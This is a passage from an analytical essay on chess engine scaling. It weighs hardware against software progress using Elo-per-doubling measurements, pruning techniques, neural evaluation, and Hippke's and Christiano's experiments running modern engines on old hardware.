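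Developers' lack of interest in small searches could make the lower part of the curve steeper, but this is a weaker explanation. One reader asked whether Stockfish was much better optimised than Houdini for small amounts of hardware. The two engines gain almost the same amount below 68,000 nodes, so there is little support for either idea as an explanation of why they differ, though both engines could be losing strength there in the same way.

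### Draws and self-play

Self-play does not cause the decline, although it may make every gain look larger. Laskos also ran Komodo 5 at half a second, one second, two seconds and four seconds per move against Houdini 3, which always had one second. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, he reports that Komodo gained 107 Elo from the first doubling, 93 from the second and 81 from the third, over at least 2,000 games at each setting.

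Draws have a larger effect. An engine that wins four times as often as it loses scores 80% if there are no draws, a gap of 241 Elo. If 80% of the games are drawn, the same ratio of wins to losses gives a score of 56%, or 42 Elo. In Hair's contribution to *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine Gaviota's gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo at 2,000 nodes per move to 124 at 128,000. Draws account for most of this decline, which Hair called an artefact. When he left them out, the gain fell only from 265 to 245.

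That is slightly overstated for Houdini, whose advantage in decisive games also shrank. It won 11 games for every loss when its budget doubled from 2,000 nodes to 4,000, but only about 4 for every loss at the largest budgets. Most of that fall came early. Between the doubling to 128,000 nodes and the one to 8 million, the ratio fell only from 5.2 to 4.1, while the ordinary Elo gain halved.

How much this matters depends on how the figure is used. Someone dividing a rise on a rating list between hardware and software has to count draws, because the list's ratings include them. The compute ratio avoids the problem because an even score is 50% regardless of how many games are drawn.

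Draws also limit how high ratings can go. In *The New Chess World Champion*, written after Komodo won the seventh TCEC season, Regan pointed out that if a 2800-rated human could draw one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating against humans couldn't exceed 3600. He also noted that the accepted estimate of the gain from doubling the speed had fallen from 50 Elo to about 30 in ten years.

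Forum members have tried to extend the measured curves to a limit, with results that depend heavily on the formula. Laskos fitted one curve that put a perfect engine at about 4870 on the CCRL scale. He also offered a simpler rule of thumb, with *N* the number of nodes per move:

gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln *N*)²

The rule gives a gain of 95 Elo at a million nodes and 42 at a billion. Another forum member added up the rule's gains and got a limit of about 4,550 to 4,600, then got a limit some 300 points lower from a different formula that fits the same matches about as well.

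### Recent engines

Newer programs gain less from the same extra time, partly because they start from a higher level. When the Stockfish project gave each version 20% more time in games of 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds a move, version 7 gained 38 Elo and version 15 gained 25. These games used openings that favoured one side, which reduces the number of draws. A 20% increase is about a quarter of a doubling, so even version 15 would have gained roughly 90 Elo from a full doubling at that very fast pace.

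At slower speeds the gains are much smaller. *time odds matches*, on Schröder's site, gives self-play results for two strong engines with neural-network evaluation. Over four successive doublings of time, from one second to sixteen, Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 Elo, and Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34.

An older engine showed a similar pattern in longer games. In *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm had Komodo 9.3 play itself on one core of a 3.5 GHz Intel processor, with 3,000 games for each of eight doublings. The first doubling, from 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds a move, added 144 Elo. The last, which raised the engine's average thinking time from 25 to 50 seconds a move, still added 51. Every doubling added nearly two plies of search depth, so each extra ply added less Elo as the search deepened.

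Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claimed that the best engines now gain almost nothing from twice the speed, while a participant in the 2025 thread *Multi-Threading at Root* assumed a gain of 50 to 80 Elo. Another forum member objected to Blass that, if he were right, one could keep halving the engines' thinking time without any loss. Blass's claim could hold for long games from balanced openings, where nearly every game is drawn, but he offered no measurements. Nobody seems to have published a ladder like Hippke's for Stockfish 17 or any later version, so neither figure has been properly tested on the engines of 2026.

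### More cores

Since the mid-2000s, much of the growth in desktop computing power has come from extra cores, which engines can't use as efficiently as a faster single core. A single core finishes searching one move before it starts the next, so alpha-beta can use the first move's score to skip some replies to later moves. Several cores start on other moves before that score is known, so they search positions that a single core would have skipped. They also duplicate some of each other's work.

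In *Stockfish 8*, fastgm measured the loss by matching two threads against one thread with twice the time. Over 3,000 games, the two-threaded side finished 6 Elo behind. Laskos converted this deficit into a speedup by assuming that a doubling of speed at that time control was worth 90 Elo. The 6 Elo was then 0.067 of a doubling, so two threads were worth 2^(1 − 0.067), or 1.91, times the speed of one. Four threads finished 18 Elo behind one thread with four times the time, which gave a speedup of 3.52.

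But the 90 Elo figure came from Komodo 9.3. If a doubling were worth only 30 Elo to Stockfish 8 at that pace, the same match would imply that two threads are equivalent to one thread running 1.74 times as fast. Any estimate of the loss from extra cores therefore depends on the Elo gained per doubling, which is uncertain.

The Stockfish project's older test with eight threads shows a larger loss. Using eight threads instead of one added 179 Elo, while giving one thread eight times as long added 218. The project calls this 82% efficiency, but that is the ratio of the Elo gains. In speed, eight threads were equivalent to one thread running about 5.5 times as fast.

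More recent tests by the project show that the loss shrinks as the search gets larger. With 64 threads and a budget of 240 million nodes for the game plus 2.4 million a move, Stockfish needed about twice as many nodes as it did with one thread to play equally well. The project extrapolates that efficiency would be at least 80% on more than 300 threads at TCEC time controls, if nodes per second increase in proportion to the number of threads. It acknowledges that this extrapolation takes "a leap of faith".

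Results from games on large machines vary widely. One poster in *Stockfish and serious hardware* reported that Stockfish gained 94 Elo going from 64 threads to 384, while another remembered an earlier test in which doubling from 16 cores to 32 gained 6 Elo. *Engine Scaling* (2021) describes a dispute over CCRL results in which Stockfish 12 was no stronger on eight cores than on one. Some blamed the testing and others the new neural network. Participants in *Elo gain by core doubling* noted that a failure to gain Elo can mean either that node speed didn't double or that the extra nodes no longer helped. Processors often lower their clock speed when all cores are busy, so testers have to record node speeds as well as results.

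### Matching processors to years

Relating a curve of strength against nodes to history requires an estimate of how many nodes a typical machine of each year could search. In 2020 Hippke matched processors to years using MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A year later he collected Stockfish 8 benchmarks from real computers and preferred those. MIPS treats instructions as interchangeable, but an engine's speed also depends on memory speed and on how well the processor handles the 64-bit numbers Stockfish uses to represent the board. The new method reduced the estimate of how much earlier Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level than PC engines of the day, from about 15 years to about 10.

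| Processor | Year | Thousand nodes per second | Nodes in 22.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1 | 22,500 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6.2 | 140,000 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127 | 2.9 million |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485 | 1.6 billion |

From the first machine to the last, speed doubled 16 times in 32 years. The growth was uneven, perhaps partly because of the benchmarks. Between 1995 and 1999, node speed rose 20-fold, although the clock became less than seven times as fast. The figures for the oldest machines are the least certain, because those machines had little memory and Stockfish 8 had to be recompiled with fewer instructions to run on them. Each of the 2021 processor's 16 cores is only about 35 times as fast as the Pentium III, and the remaining factor of 16 is subject to losses from parallel search.

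The 2026 edition of SPEC's CPU suite, a standard processor test, includes a Stockfish benchmark, *706.stockfish_r*, with separate workloads for the older hand-written evaluation and for NNUE. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, about seven times the speed of Stockfish 8 on the 2021 desktop, though the two versions do different work at each position.

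How much Elo faster hardware adds depends on how fast the hardware already is. On Hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 gains about 430 Elo from the sixfold increase in speed between the 386 and the Pentium, but only about 270 from the 20-fold increase between the Pentium and the Pentium III. The ladder ends at 17.5 million nodes, six and a half doublings short of the 2021 desktop's budget. Those doublings would add about 90 Elo at 14 each, the last gain Hippke measured, or almost 300 at the 45 each that Schröder found for Stockfish 9 in slow games, before any deduction for the cores.

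## Which software improvements depend on bigger computers

As computers got faster, chess programmers added some techniques that would have been useless on the machines of the 1990s. How a technique behaves on an old machine determines where it falls in Christiano's three-way split. A faster move generator helps on any machine and raises the compute ratio R equally at every level of play. Other techniques run on an old machine but save more work as the search gets larger, so they raise R most at the new level. A few can't run on the old machine at all, so they leave R unchanged at the old level and their whole effect counts as adaptation.

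### The branching-factor argument

The largest claim for software came up on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, in 2008. At a tournament that year Robert Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, had said that hardware deserved most of the credit for stronger play. CRoberson, in *Hardware vs Software*, disagreed. He put the effective branching factor at 40 for plain minimax, 6 for alpha-beta, 4 for the programs of the early 1990s and 2 for those of 2008. For a search of 20 plies, the step from 4 to 2 saves

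4^20 / 2^20 = 2^20 = 1,048,576

times the work. He doubted that hardware had become a million times faster since 1992.

The saving is much smaller in a shallow search.

| Depth in plies | Nodes at factor 4 | Nodes at factor 2 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |

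The last two columns are identical because 4^*d* is the square of 2^*d*. If the new program searches *N* nodes, the old one needs *N*² nodes to reach the same depth. If depth were all that mattered, R would be about 1,000 for a new engine searching 1,000 nodes and about a million for one searching a million, so programmers would have produced enormous adaptation just by pruning the search tree.

Uri Blass agreed with CRoberson that software had recently improved faster than hardware, but he said the branching factor didn't prove it, because programs that prune more play worse at the same depth. A search in 2008 reached 20 plies by skipping or skimming most of the moves that a 1992 program would have examined. Hyatt likewise said that a modern ply contained more errors than an old one. The million-fold figure would be right only if none of the skipped moves mattered.

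### Null-move pruning

Much of the trimming came from two techniques. Null-move pruning starts by letting the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid. Suppose it is White's turn and Black already has an alternative that limits White to a score of 1 pawn (beta). After White passes, the program searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. If White still scores at least 1 pawn, a real move would almost certainly score at least as well, so the program abandons the position without searching any of White's moves.

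Programmers write R for the number of plies they take off this test search, in addition to the ply used by the pass. We'll call it the reduction to avoid confusion with the compute ratio. With a branching factor of 6, a reduction of 2 means the test takes about 1/36 as much computation as searching one real move. The method fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. The Soviet team behind the program Kaissa described such a "blank" move in 1975 and already knew about this danger.

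A pass can also hide threats if the search is shallow. Hyatt, posting as bob in *Hardware vs Software*, described a 5-ply search in which the program passes at the third ply with a reduction of 2. The program has looked at two real moves, and the pass and the reduction use up the other three plies. A fork takes one move to set up and another to win material, so the program doesn't see it. Hyatt had used a reduction of 1 at the 1989 world championship, and he said from experience that 2 was bad at depths of 4 or 5 plies. He also claimed there that a reduction of 3 would "fail miserably" on a 60 MHz Pentium.

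Blass disagreed, arguing that many engines also try checks when they extend the search past its nominal depth, so they would still detect a threat of mate in one. A 5-ply search would probably miss a longer mating threat with or without null moves. He also pointed out that nobody had shown a modern program to be weaker with null moves than without them, even at one second per game.

The PCs of the mid-1990s searched deeper than Hyatt's example. By his own count, Crafty searched about 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium. At three minutes a move, that is 3.6 million nodes, enough for 8 plies at a branching factor of 6. A pass at the third ply with a reduction of 2 then leaves 3 plies to see a threat. Another participant recalled that Frans Morsch used null moves repeatedly within a line in Fritz and won the world title with it. Fritz won that title on a 90 MHz Pentium, so 1995 hardware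 was fast enough for null-move pruning. Hyatt's narrower claim about a reduction of 3 is plausible, but he offered no test of it.

The best reduction depends on other parts of the program as well as on speed. Crafty once used a reduction of 3 far from the end of a line and 2 near it. After Hyatt added checks to the extended search, he could use 3 everywhere, and the engine got stronger.

### Late move reductions

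Late move reductions rely on the order in which an engine tries moves. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones a ply or more shallower. If a later move beats the best score so far, the engine searches it again at full depth. The reductions accumulate along a line, so the engine searches an unlikely reply to an unlikely move only shallowly.

The idea went unused for years, although existing hardware could have run it. Hyatt and another programmer, Bruce Moreland, tried it early, made no progress and dropped it as too dangerous, which Hyatt thought it probably was at the time. Tord Romstad, who later promoted it, recalled that most of the programmers he persuaded to try it reported that it didn't work. Interest revived with the engine Fruit. According to Ed Schröder, the author of Rebel, the difficulty was finding the right parameters. The technique therefore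 depended partly on the ability to test many settings, which I discuss below with the other uses of computing in development.

Hyatt measured both techniques by switching them off in Crafty and playing about 62,000 very fast games with each version against other engines. The full program, rated 2637, lost about 40 Elo without null moves, about 40 without late move reductions and about 120 without either. H. G. Muller replied that the gains overlap. Each technique alone adds 80 Elo to the program with neither, but the two together add only 120, because both save time by searching the same unpromising lines less deeply. Schröder gained only about 30 Elo from late move reductions and 20 to 30 from null moves, because Rebel already had its own methods for skipping moves.

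These gains are far smaller than a million-fold saving would give. In the same thread Hyatt valued a doubling of speed at roughly 75 Elo, so 120 Elo is worth 1.6 doublings, or a threefold increase in speed. The comparison is not entirely fair to CRoberson, because Crafty kept its other pruning methods and the games were too fast for deep searches. Even so, a factor of three is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning these moves doesn't weaken play.

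Hyatt also reported that null moves gained less Elo as searches got deeper. A doubling of speed also gains less in a deep search, so this result doesn't show that null moves help slow machines most. Suppose null moves add 80 Elo where a doubling adds 160, and 40 Elo in a deeper search where a doubling adds 40. The Elo gain has halved, but null moves have gone from being worth half a doubling to a full one. Hyatt's tests would need to measure the gain from a doubling at each depth to show whether the compute ratio rises or falls.

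### Futility pruning and move counts

Near the end of a line, an engine can often predict that a quiet move won't rescue a bad position. Futility pruning adds a safety margin to the current score and skips the quiet moves if the total is no higher than alpha, the score the side to move is already guaranteed elsewhere in the search.

Hyatt gave Crafty's margins in *move count based pruning*, a 2010 discussion with Don. They were 125 centipawns with one or two plies left and 300 with three or four. Suppose White is 400 centipawns behind with three plies left, and alpha is 0. Adding the margin gives −100, which is below alpha, so Crafty skips White's quiet moves. If White is only 200 behind, the total is +100 and the search continues. Engines still examine captures and checks, and they turn the method off when the side to move is in check.

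Hyatt's experience is only weak evidence that programmers pruned further from the end of the line as searches deepened. In *Hard pruning history*, BB+ recalled that the programmer Ernst Heinz had used such rules with up to three plies left. Another post there, evidently Hyatt's, says that he had used four for a couple of years. It adds that Cray Blitz, his earlier program for Cray supercomputers, already searched its last four plies selectively, and that going further seemed too risky in 1995 and still did. The limit had stayed the same through some 15 years of faster hardware. Later programmers did go further. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Futility Pruning*, modern engines also prune well before the end of a line, with margins that grow with the remaining depth.

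A cruder rule skips moves only because they come late in the list. A programmer posting as silentshark skipped quiet moves after the first 7 with one ply left, 11 with two, 23 with three and 35 with four, and gained about 20 Elo over 1,300 games. When Hyatt replaced Crafty's futility pruning with this rule, the engine's rating fell from about 2675 to 2596 over 60,000 games. The new rule pruned less, so Crafty searched at least twice as many nodes to reach the same depth. silentshark suspected that move ordering also contributed, because Crafty didn't sort most of its quiet moves and the rule would therefore discard good and bad ones alike.

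All these pruning rules need very little memory and only a few instructions, so a 1990s machine could have run them. They work better with more compute, although nobody in these discussions measured how much.

### Tables that need memory

Engines sort quiet moves with history tables. When a move is good enough to end the search of a position, the engine raises the count for that piece moving to that square. It later tries moves with high counts first and searches those with low counts less deeply. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, the table has 768 entries, which even a small computer can hold.

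Modern engines also keep continuation histories, which record how well a move works after a particular earlier move. A table of all such pairs has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, and takes 1.2 MB at two bytes each. A mid-1990s PC had enough main memory for that but would have filled the table slowly. Stockfish 8 searches 140,000 nodes a move on a 75 MHz Pentium, which is only one node for every four entries. The table would still help, because useful moves are concentrated in a small part of it and the counts carry over between turns, but it would help less than on a machine that searches millions of nodes a second.

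The effect of a transposition table's size should be treated separately from the effect of the technique itself. Hippke estimates in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that table size is worth a few Elo, but this applies to PCs, where even a small table holds many positions. At 16 bytes an entry, a 2 MB table holds about 131,000. The Mephisto Nigel Short, an 8-bit chess computer from 1993, had 8 KB of working memory, which would hold 512 entries if the program used it for nothing else. A 1990s PC therefore loses little from its smaller table, but a dedicated chess computer of the same decade could hardly use the technique.

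Endgame tables need far more storage. Their builders work backwards from finished positions to find the result of every position with a given number of pieces. No 1990s player could have stored the 140 TB seven-piece set, yet Hippke estimated that it adds only about 50 Elo. So a technique that depends on modern hardware isn't necessarily important. Removing endgame tables from a comparison would change the total much less than removing null moves and late move reductions, which an old PC could run.

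### Wider registers and more cores

Some designs run on old processors but suit newer ones better. A bitboard, for example, is a 64-bit number with one bit per square of the board. A 64-bit processor can use bitboards to find every pawn on an attacked square with one instruction, while a 32-bit processor needs two.

In the 2010 thread *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, Don and Hyatt disagreed over whether this counts as hardware or software progress. Don argued that Hyatt had designed Crafty for future 64-bit machines, so its old speeds understated what a 1995 computer could do. Hyatt replied that Crafty was as fast as any program he had seen on 32-bit machines. He added that David Slate had used bitboards in the 1970s program Chess 4.0, which was the fastest of its era even though it needed two instructions to update each board.

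The same 1995 version of Crafty searched 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 4 million on one core of a later Xeon, a 200-fold increase. Don had measured about a 100-fold increase for Rebel on one core of a different modern chip, and he thought recompiling Rebel for that chip would bring the figure to between 100 and 200. Part of the gap may come from the chips and the compiler. The rest comes from the programs' design, so the speedup from a faster processor depends on the software running on it.

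Parallel search is a clearer case, because it is useless on a single-core machine. The program divides the search tree among several cores, which share results through the transposition table. Hyatt measured a speedup of 3.4 on four cores. An old engine that can use only one of those cores would need 3.4 times as long just to offset its lack of parallel search. It would not have this disadvantage on a single-core 1995 PC.

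The losses from splitting the tree are also hard to classify as a hardware or software matter. Hyatt estimated that the best single chip of 2008 ran Crafty at 200 times the node speed of the best of 1998. In *Hardware vs Software*, Dirt asked whether Hyatt should lower the figure, since four cores don't speed up the search fourfold. Hyatt answered that failing to use the available computing power was a software problem, but he was willing to accept 170. Blass asked how a programmer in 1999 could have known that a search was efficient on more than eight cores without such a machine to test it on. Crafty had a parallel search by 1998, and supercomputer programs had one earlier, so the idea didn't depend on multi-core PCs, though ordinary players couldn't benefit from it until those PCs arrived.

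### Neural networks

NNUE, Stockfish's evaluation network, saves computation because a single move changes few of its inputs. The network in Stockfish 12 has about 41,000 inputs for each side. Each input stands for one combination of that side's king position and another piece on a particular square, and about 30 are active at a time. The first layer keeps 256 sums for each side, and every active input adds one weight to each sum. Computing one side's sums from scratch therefore takes about 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. After an ordinary move without a capture, one input turns off and another turns on, so the program can update the old sums with 256 subtractions and 256 additions. When a king moves, the program has to rebuild the sums for that side. A few much smaller layers then turn the sums into a score.

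Vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, make the network's evaluation fast enough for an alpha-beta search. A modern desktop processor can add 16 of the network's 16-bit numbers in one instruction. Even so, the evaluation and other added features slow the engine down. A test posted in *The future of computer chess* found that Stockfish 17.1 searched about 35% as many nodes a second as Stockfish 6.

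The mid-1990s Pentium had no vector instructions, and the original NNUE network takes up about 20 MB, more memory than many PCs of the time had. A smaller network would fit, but each evaluation would still take longer than a simple hand-written one. Hull, in *harware vs software advances*, raised this concern about modern methods generally. If they require too much work at each node, a slow machine may never search deeply enough to benefit. Some form of NNUE could therefore have run on a 1995 PC, but it is unclear whether it would have beaten the best hand-written evaluation on that hardware.

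Leela Chess Zero depends much more on hardware. Its network takes a position as input and returns an estimate of the result and a probability for each legal move. The search repeatedly follows promising moves down the tree, evaluates a new position at the end and uses the result to update the estimates along the way. It examines far fewer positions than Stockfish because each evaluation takes so much computation. The larger networks of 2018 and 2019 needed roughly 1.5 billion multiplications per position, which graphics processors make practical by performing thousands at a time. A 90 MHz Pentium performing one multiplication per clock cycle would have taken about 17 seconds to evaluate one position.

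Recent Stockfish networks learn from positions that Leela evaluated, so Stockfish benefits from graphics processors even though its users don't need one. This lends some support to Thorsten Czub, a longtime participant in computer chess, who argued in *The future of computer chess* that NNUE was a side effect of Leela's use of graphics processors. But his history is doubtful, since NNUE came to chess from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Blass also corrected his impression that Stockfish runs on graphics processors.

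### Computing used in development

Some improvements need no extra computing during a game but took a great deal of computing to find. Hyatt's comparison of four versions of Crafty required 256,000 games, which his university cluster could play in about eight hours. At one minute a game, a single PC would have needed 178 days. A PC from 1996 would have needed more than six years to play games of the same quality, because it ran Crafty at about 75,000 nodes a second, compared with a million on each processor in the cluster.

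Developers need so many games because most improvements are small. silentshark's gain of 20 Elo over 1,300 games had a margin of error of roughly 17 Elo either way, so the true gain could have been almost nothing. Hyatt said that many ideas that "sounded good" hurt Crafty, though quick tests had not shown this. With the cluster, he could get a reliable answer within an hour.

The Stockfish project does this on a larger scale through Fishtest, a system that distributes test games among volunteers' computers. Its developers also use Fishtest to tune the engine's numerical settings automatically. The system changes many settings slightly in random directions, plays games between the altered versions, moves the settings towards whichever version scores better, and repeats this thousands of times. The Stockfish team called reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine" in its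 announcement of version 17.1. In *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek described these resources as effectively a supercomputer cluster and said that today's Stockfish wouldn't exist if its developers had been limited to the phones on which many people run it.

Christiano's quotient mostly does not measure this dependence. Once Hyatt had found his four futility margins, a 1995 PC could have used them as easily as any other margins. They would make the engine more efficient on both the old machine and the new one, so they would raise R at both levels and count as better software. In this respect, adaptation therefore probably understates how much of the progress depended on bigger computers.

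Tuning an engine for newer hardware can also make it play worse on an old machine. A participant in *Hardware vs Software* said programmers tune their engines to the hardware they have at home. In *move count based pruning*, Hyatt said he had always adjusted his programs to the speed available, and that a programmer with only 5,000 nodes a second would be much more careful about how to use them.

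### Hardware or software?

In the 2008 thread, Don asked whether techniques that become useful only when a machine has enough speed or memory count as advances in hardware or software. He doubted that null moves and late move reductions would help much on ancient hardware, and thought transposition tables clearly had to wait for more memory. Miguel (posting as michiguel) answered that they were neither, and called this "a synergistic effect."

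Hyatt proposed a separate category for software features "only possible because of hardware improvements", but he still counted them as a direct result of hardware. Don took a similar view at the time. He bet that a programmer sent back in time with modern knowledge couldn't write a significantly better program, or at least that the gain wouldn't exceed what a couple of years of faster computers would provide. Blass replied that the techniques work at every speed. He suggested testing this with a match between Rybka 3, the strongest engine of 2008, running on hardware from 2000, and any program from 2000 running on then-current hardware.

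Chris Whittington, who had been writing chess programs since the 8-bit era, made the same argument in October 2025. He said in *The future of computer chess* that people were confusing algorithmic progress with progress made possible by faster machines and larger memories. He guessed that little would remain after removing the second kind, and said that NNUE was possible only with a lot of memory. "Exactly!" Folkert van Heusden replied, "I could barely fit it in 320 kB ram!" Van Heusden may have been agreeing or joking. Since 320 kB is a lot for an 8-bit computer but very little for a 1995 PC, his example supports Whittington only if the comparison goes back to the 1980s.

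Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, cited a 2020 match in which a version of Stockfish from before NNUE crushed Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005, although Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time. He argued in *The future of computer chess* that this Stockfish would run well on a 2005 PC. His own had 2 GB of memory, and he said 512 MB would have been plenty. Whittington answered that speed has effects of its own, since Stockfish quickly builds up knowledge about a position as it searches. But Stockfish had very little time to do this in the match, so the result is hard to explain that way. The match doesn't test Whittington's example of NNUE, which that version didn't use.

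Whittington then proposed limiting Stockfish to 64 KB for its tables. He still expected it to win, but thought most of the progress had depended on hardware. De Man objected to the baseline, asking why it should be 1980s machines rather than those of the 1950s. He joked that by Whittington's reasoning there had been no software progress since 1948, because later programmers all had better hardware than Alan Turing.

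His joke identifies what the two sides left unsettled. A technique is "impossible without bigger computers" only in relation to a particular older computer, and the answers change quickly from one baseline to the next:

| Technique | 8-bit chess computer with 8 KB | 90 MHz Pentium, 1995 | Desktop PC, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null moves, late move reductions | Doubtful in shallow searches | Null moves worked; reductions probably would have | Work |
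| Transposition table | Almost no room | Works | Works |
| Continuation histories | Impossible | Fit, but fill slowly | Work |
| Parallel search | Useless | Useless on one core | Useful on two cores |
| NNUE | Impossible at normal size | Only with a small network | Works, but more slowly |
| Leela's large network | Impossible | Impossible in practice | Far too slow |

Whittington also asked de Man to imagine someone extending endgame tables from ten pieces to eleven by adding memory. If the program that builds the tables stays the same, the extra piece comes entirely from hardware. Credit is harder to assign when someone also had to invent a method that the new machine made worthwhile. Kominek called the relationship between hardware and software a "causal loop" and thought that nobody could fully separate their contributions. A match between old and new engines doesn't require assigning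 credit for each invention, because it measures only how much computation each program needs on a stated machine.

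## New engines on old or restricted hardware

Two years before Christiano described his experiment, Hippke ran something close to the half of it that tests new engines on old hardware. He wanted to measure "hardware overhang", which he defined as having enough computing power but algorithms too poor to use it well. In an overhang, a better program can immediately do a task on machines people already own. Hippke was interested in AI generally, and he used chess because Elo ratings make progress easy to measure.

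### Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation. He ran about 10,000 simulated matches between it and two sets of opponents: slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, which fixed the rating scale. He simulated slower machines by cutting the number of nodes a copy could search in a game, then used MIPS to match the speeds to years.

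Stockfish 8 fell below 3000 Elo when Hippke cut its compute from 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand. At 68 MIPS it dropped to 2850, which he took as Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop chip introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. On this estimate, a home computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special chess chips. Hippke put the maximum overhang, the lead of hardware over software, at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

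The gap was smaller at the speed of 386 computers. Hippke's explanation was that no algorithm can do much on very slow hardware. This matters for Christiano's question because a gap that narrows at lower levels of play means that the compute ratio R grows with the level of play. The pattern is stronger than it looks, because Hippke compared Stockfish 8 with the leading engine of each date. The gap shrank at earlier dates even though the older engines were more years of software progress behind Stockfish 8.

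He also tried Leela Chess Zero, which lost strength faster than Stockfish when he slowed it down. He estimated that it would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need only half as much compute to reach the same rating. Some older machines couldn't have run the network at all.

### From MIPS to measured speeds

One reader thought comparing machines by MIPS might understate how well old ones play chess. Processors have improved faster than memory, so a modern chip spends more of its cycles waiting for data. An old chip might therefore search more nodes per instruction than a new one.

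Hippke replied with benchmarks of Stockfish 9 that show the opposite. A 150 MHz Pentium with 282 MIPS searched 5,626 nodes a second, or 20 per MIPS. An AMD Ryzen 1800 with 304,510 MIPS searched 14.4 million, or 47 per MIPS. Hippke swapped the two ratios but correctly concluded that the overhang should be a little smaller. Counting MIPS equally on both chips had overstated the old chip's chess speed by a factor of more than two. If computers double in speed every 18 months, correcting this shortens the overhang by almost two years.

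Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using measured node rates. Stockfish 8 now reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the PC engines on SSDF's list reached it in about 2006.

The node counts in that post don't support a date of 1997, however. On Hippke's ladder of Stockfish 8 ratings, 2850 Elo requires about 83,000 nodes a move. He allowed 22.5 seconds a move, so a machine needs to search only 3,700 nodes a second, and his benchmark for a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 is 6,200. Rating Kasparov 100 Elo higher would raise the requirement to about 123,000 nodes a move, which the Pentium could still manage. At the three minutes a move typical of championship games, even a 386 would be fast enough. A date of 1997 would fit if each move took about one second, so Hippke may have mistakenly plotted nodes per move against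 nodes per second. His figures suggest a date in the first half of the 1990s, close to his original answer.

The 2006 date is also doubtful. SSDF was still testing on its 2001 Athlon, so an engine on a new PC would have reached the same level earlier. Correcting the date makes the overhang smaller, while the other correction makes it larger. About ten years is still a reasonable summary, but the agreement between Hippke's two posts adds little support for it.

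Both dates also depend on treating engine ratings as human ratings. A participant in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020) described the CCRL scale as roughly anchored to how a 2700-rated human would perform at 40 moves in 40 minutes, but Kasparov's 2850 came from slower games against people. A compute ratio between two engines avoids this problem because it doesn't use human ratings.

### Stockfish 8 against the champion of 1995

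The result closest to Christiano's design appeared in his December 2021 forum comment, which included graphs from Hippke. The graphs compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the old engine he had proposed. Christiano concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, which makes R at the old level about 50.

Modern hardware would have reduced the cost by far more. Christiano wrote that someone with today's computers could have won while spending "way more than 1000x less" on compute. He inferred that software had contributed several times less than hardware at the 1995 level of play, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster. He added that a project that had 20 years of chess progress in advance could have spent 50 times less than its leading rival, and that the factor would be much larger if the rival were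 Deep Blue.

He chose Stockfish 8 over a version with NNUE to exclude the compute used in development and consider only what an engine uses during play.

The winning searches would have been roughly 27,000 nodes each. If Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 nodes a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, it should search about 7,400 on the 90 MHz model that Fritz used, or 1.3 million in three minutes, and a fiftieth of that is 27,000. Around that size, Stockfish 8 gains more than 200 Elo each time its node count doubles, so an error of 100 Elo in Fritz's rating would change the factor of 50 by less than half. The factor is much more sensitive to the Pentium's true node speed and to how badly Stockfish 8 plays in searches its developers never tuned it for.

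Christiano also thought the tournament's time controls were similar to those of Stockfish's short test games, which last about a minute. World championship games last hours. If the curves were based on the faster pace, they compared the two engines at a far smaller compute budget than Fritz really had, and R might be higher at Fritz's actual budget.

Readers can't settle this because the work was never fully written up. In the same comment, Christiano apologised and said that he or Hippke should publish a summary "at some point", but neither seems to have done so. The factor of 50 is the best available figure for R at the old level, but it is an informal reading of a graph.

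### Matches with a handicap

Other people have tested new engines on weak hardware by playing matches, usually to win an argument about software progress or to find out how slow a machine could be and still beat a grandmaster, so none of the matches follows Christiano's design.

| Newer engine | Rival | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3, one 1.2 GHz core | Deep Shredder 11, four 2.4 GHz cores | 39 | 20–19 |
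| Rybka 3, one 1.2 GHz core | Zappa Mexico II, four 2.4 GHz cores | 40 | 20–20 |
| Komodo 8, smartphone | Deep Shredder 10, quad-core i7 desktop | 6 | 5–1 |
| Stockfish 12, emulated 1990s Macintosh | Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer | 42 | 41.5–0.5 |
| Stockfish 13, emulated 1990s Macintosh | Mephisto Genius, a dedicated chess computer | 59 | 54–5 |
| Stockfish 17.1, slowed Raspberry Pi, 1/30 of the time | Stockfish 1.0, one desktop core | 100 | 36–64 |
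| Stockfish 17.1, slowed Raspberry Pi, 1/15 of the time | Stockfish 1.0, one desktop core | 100 | 59.5–40.5 |

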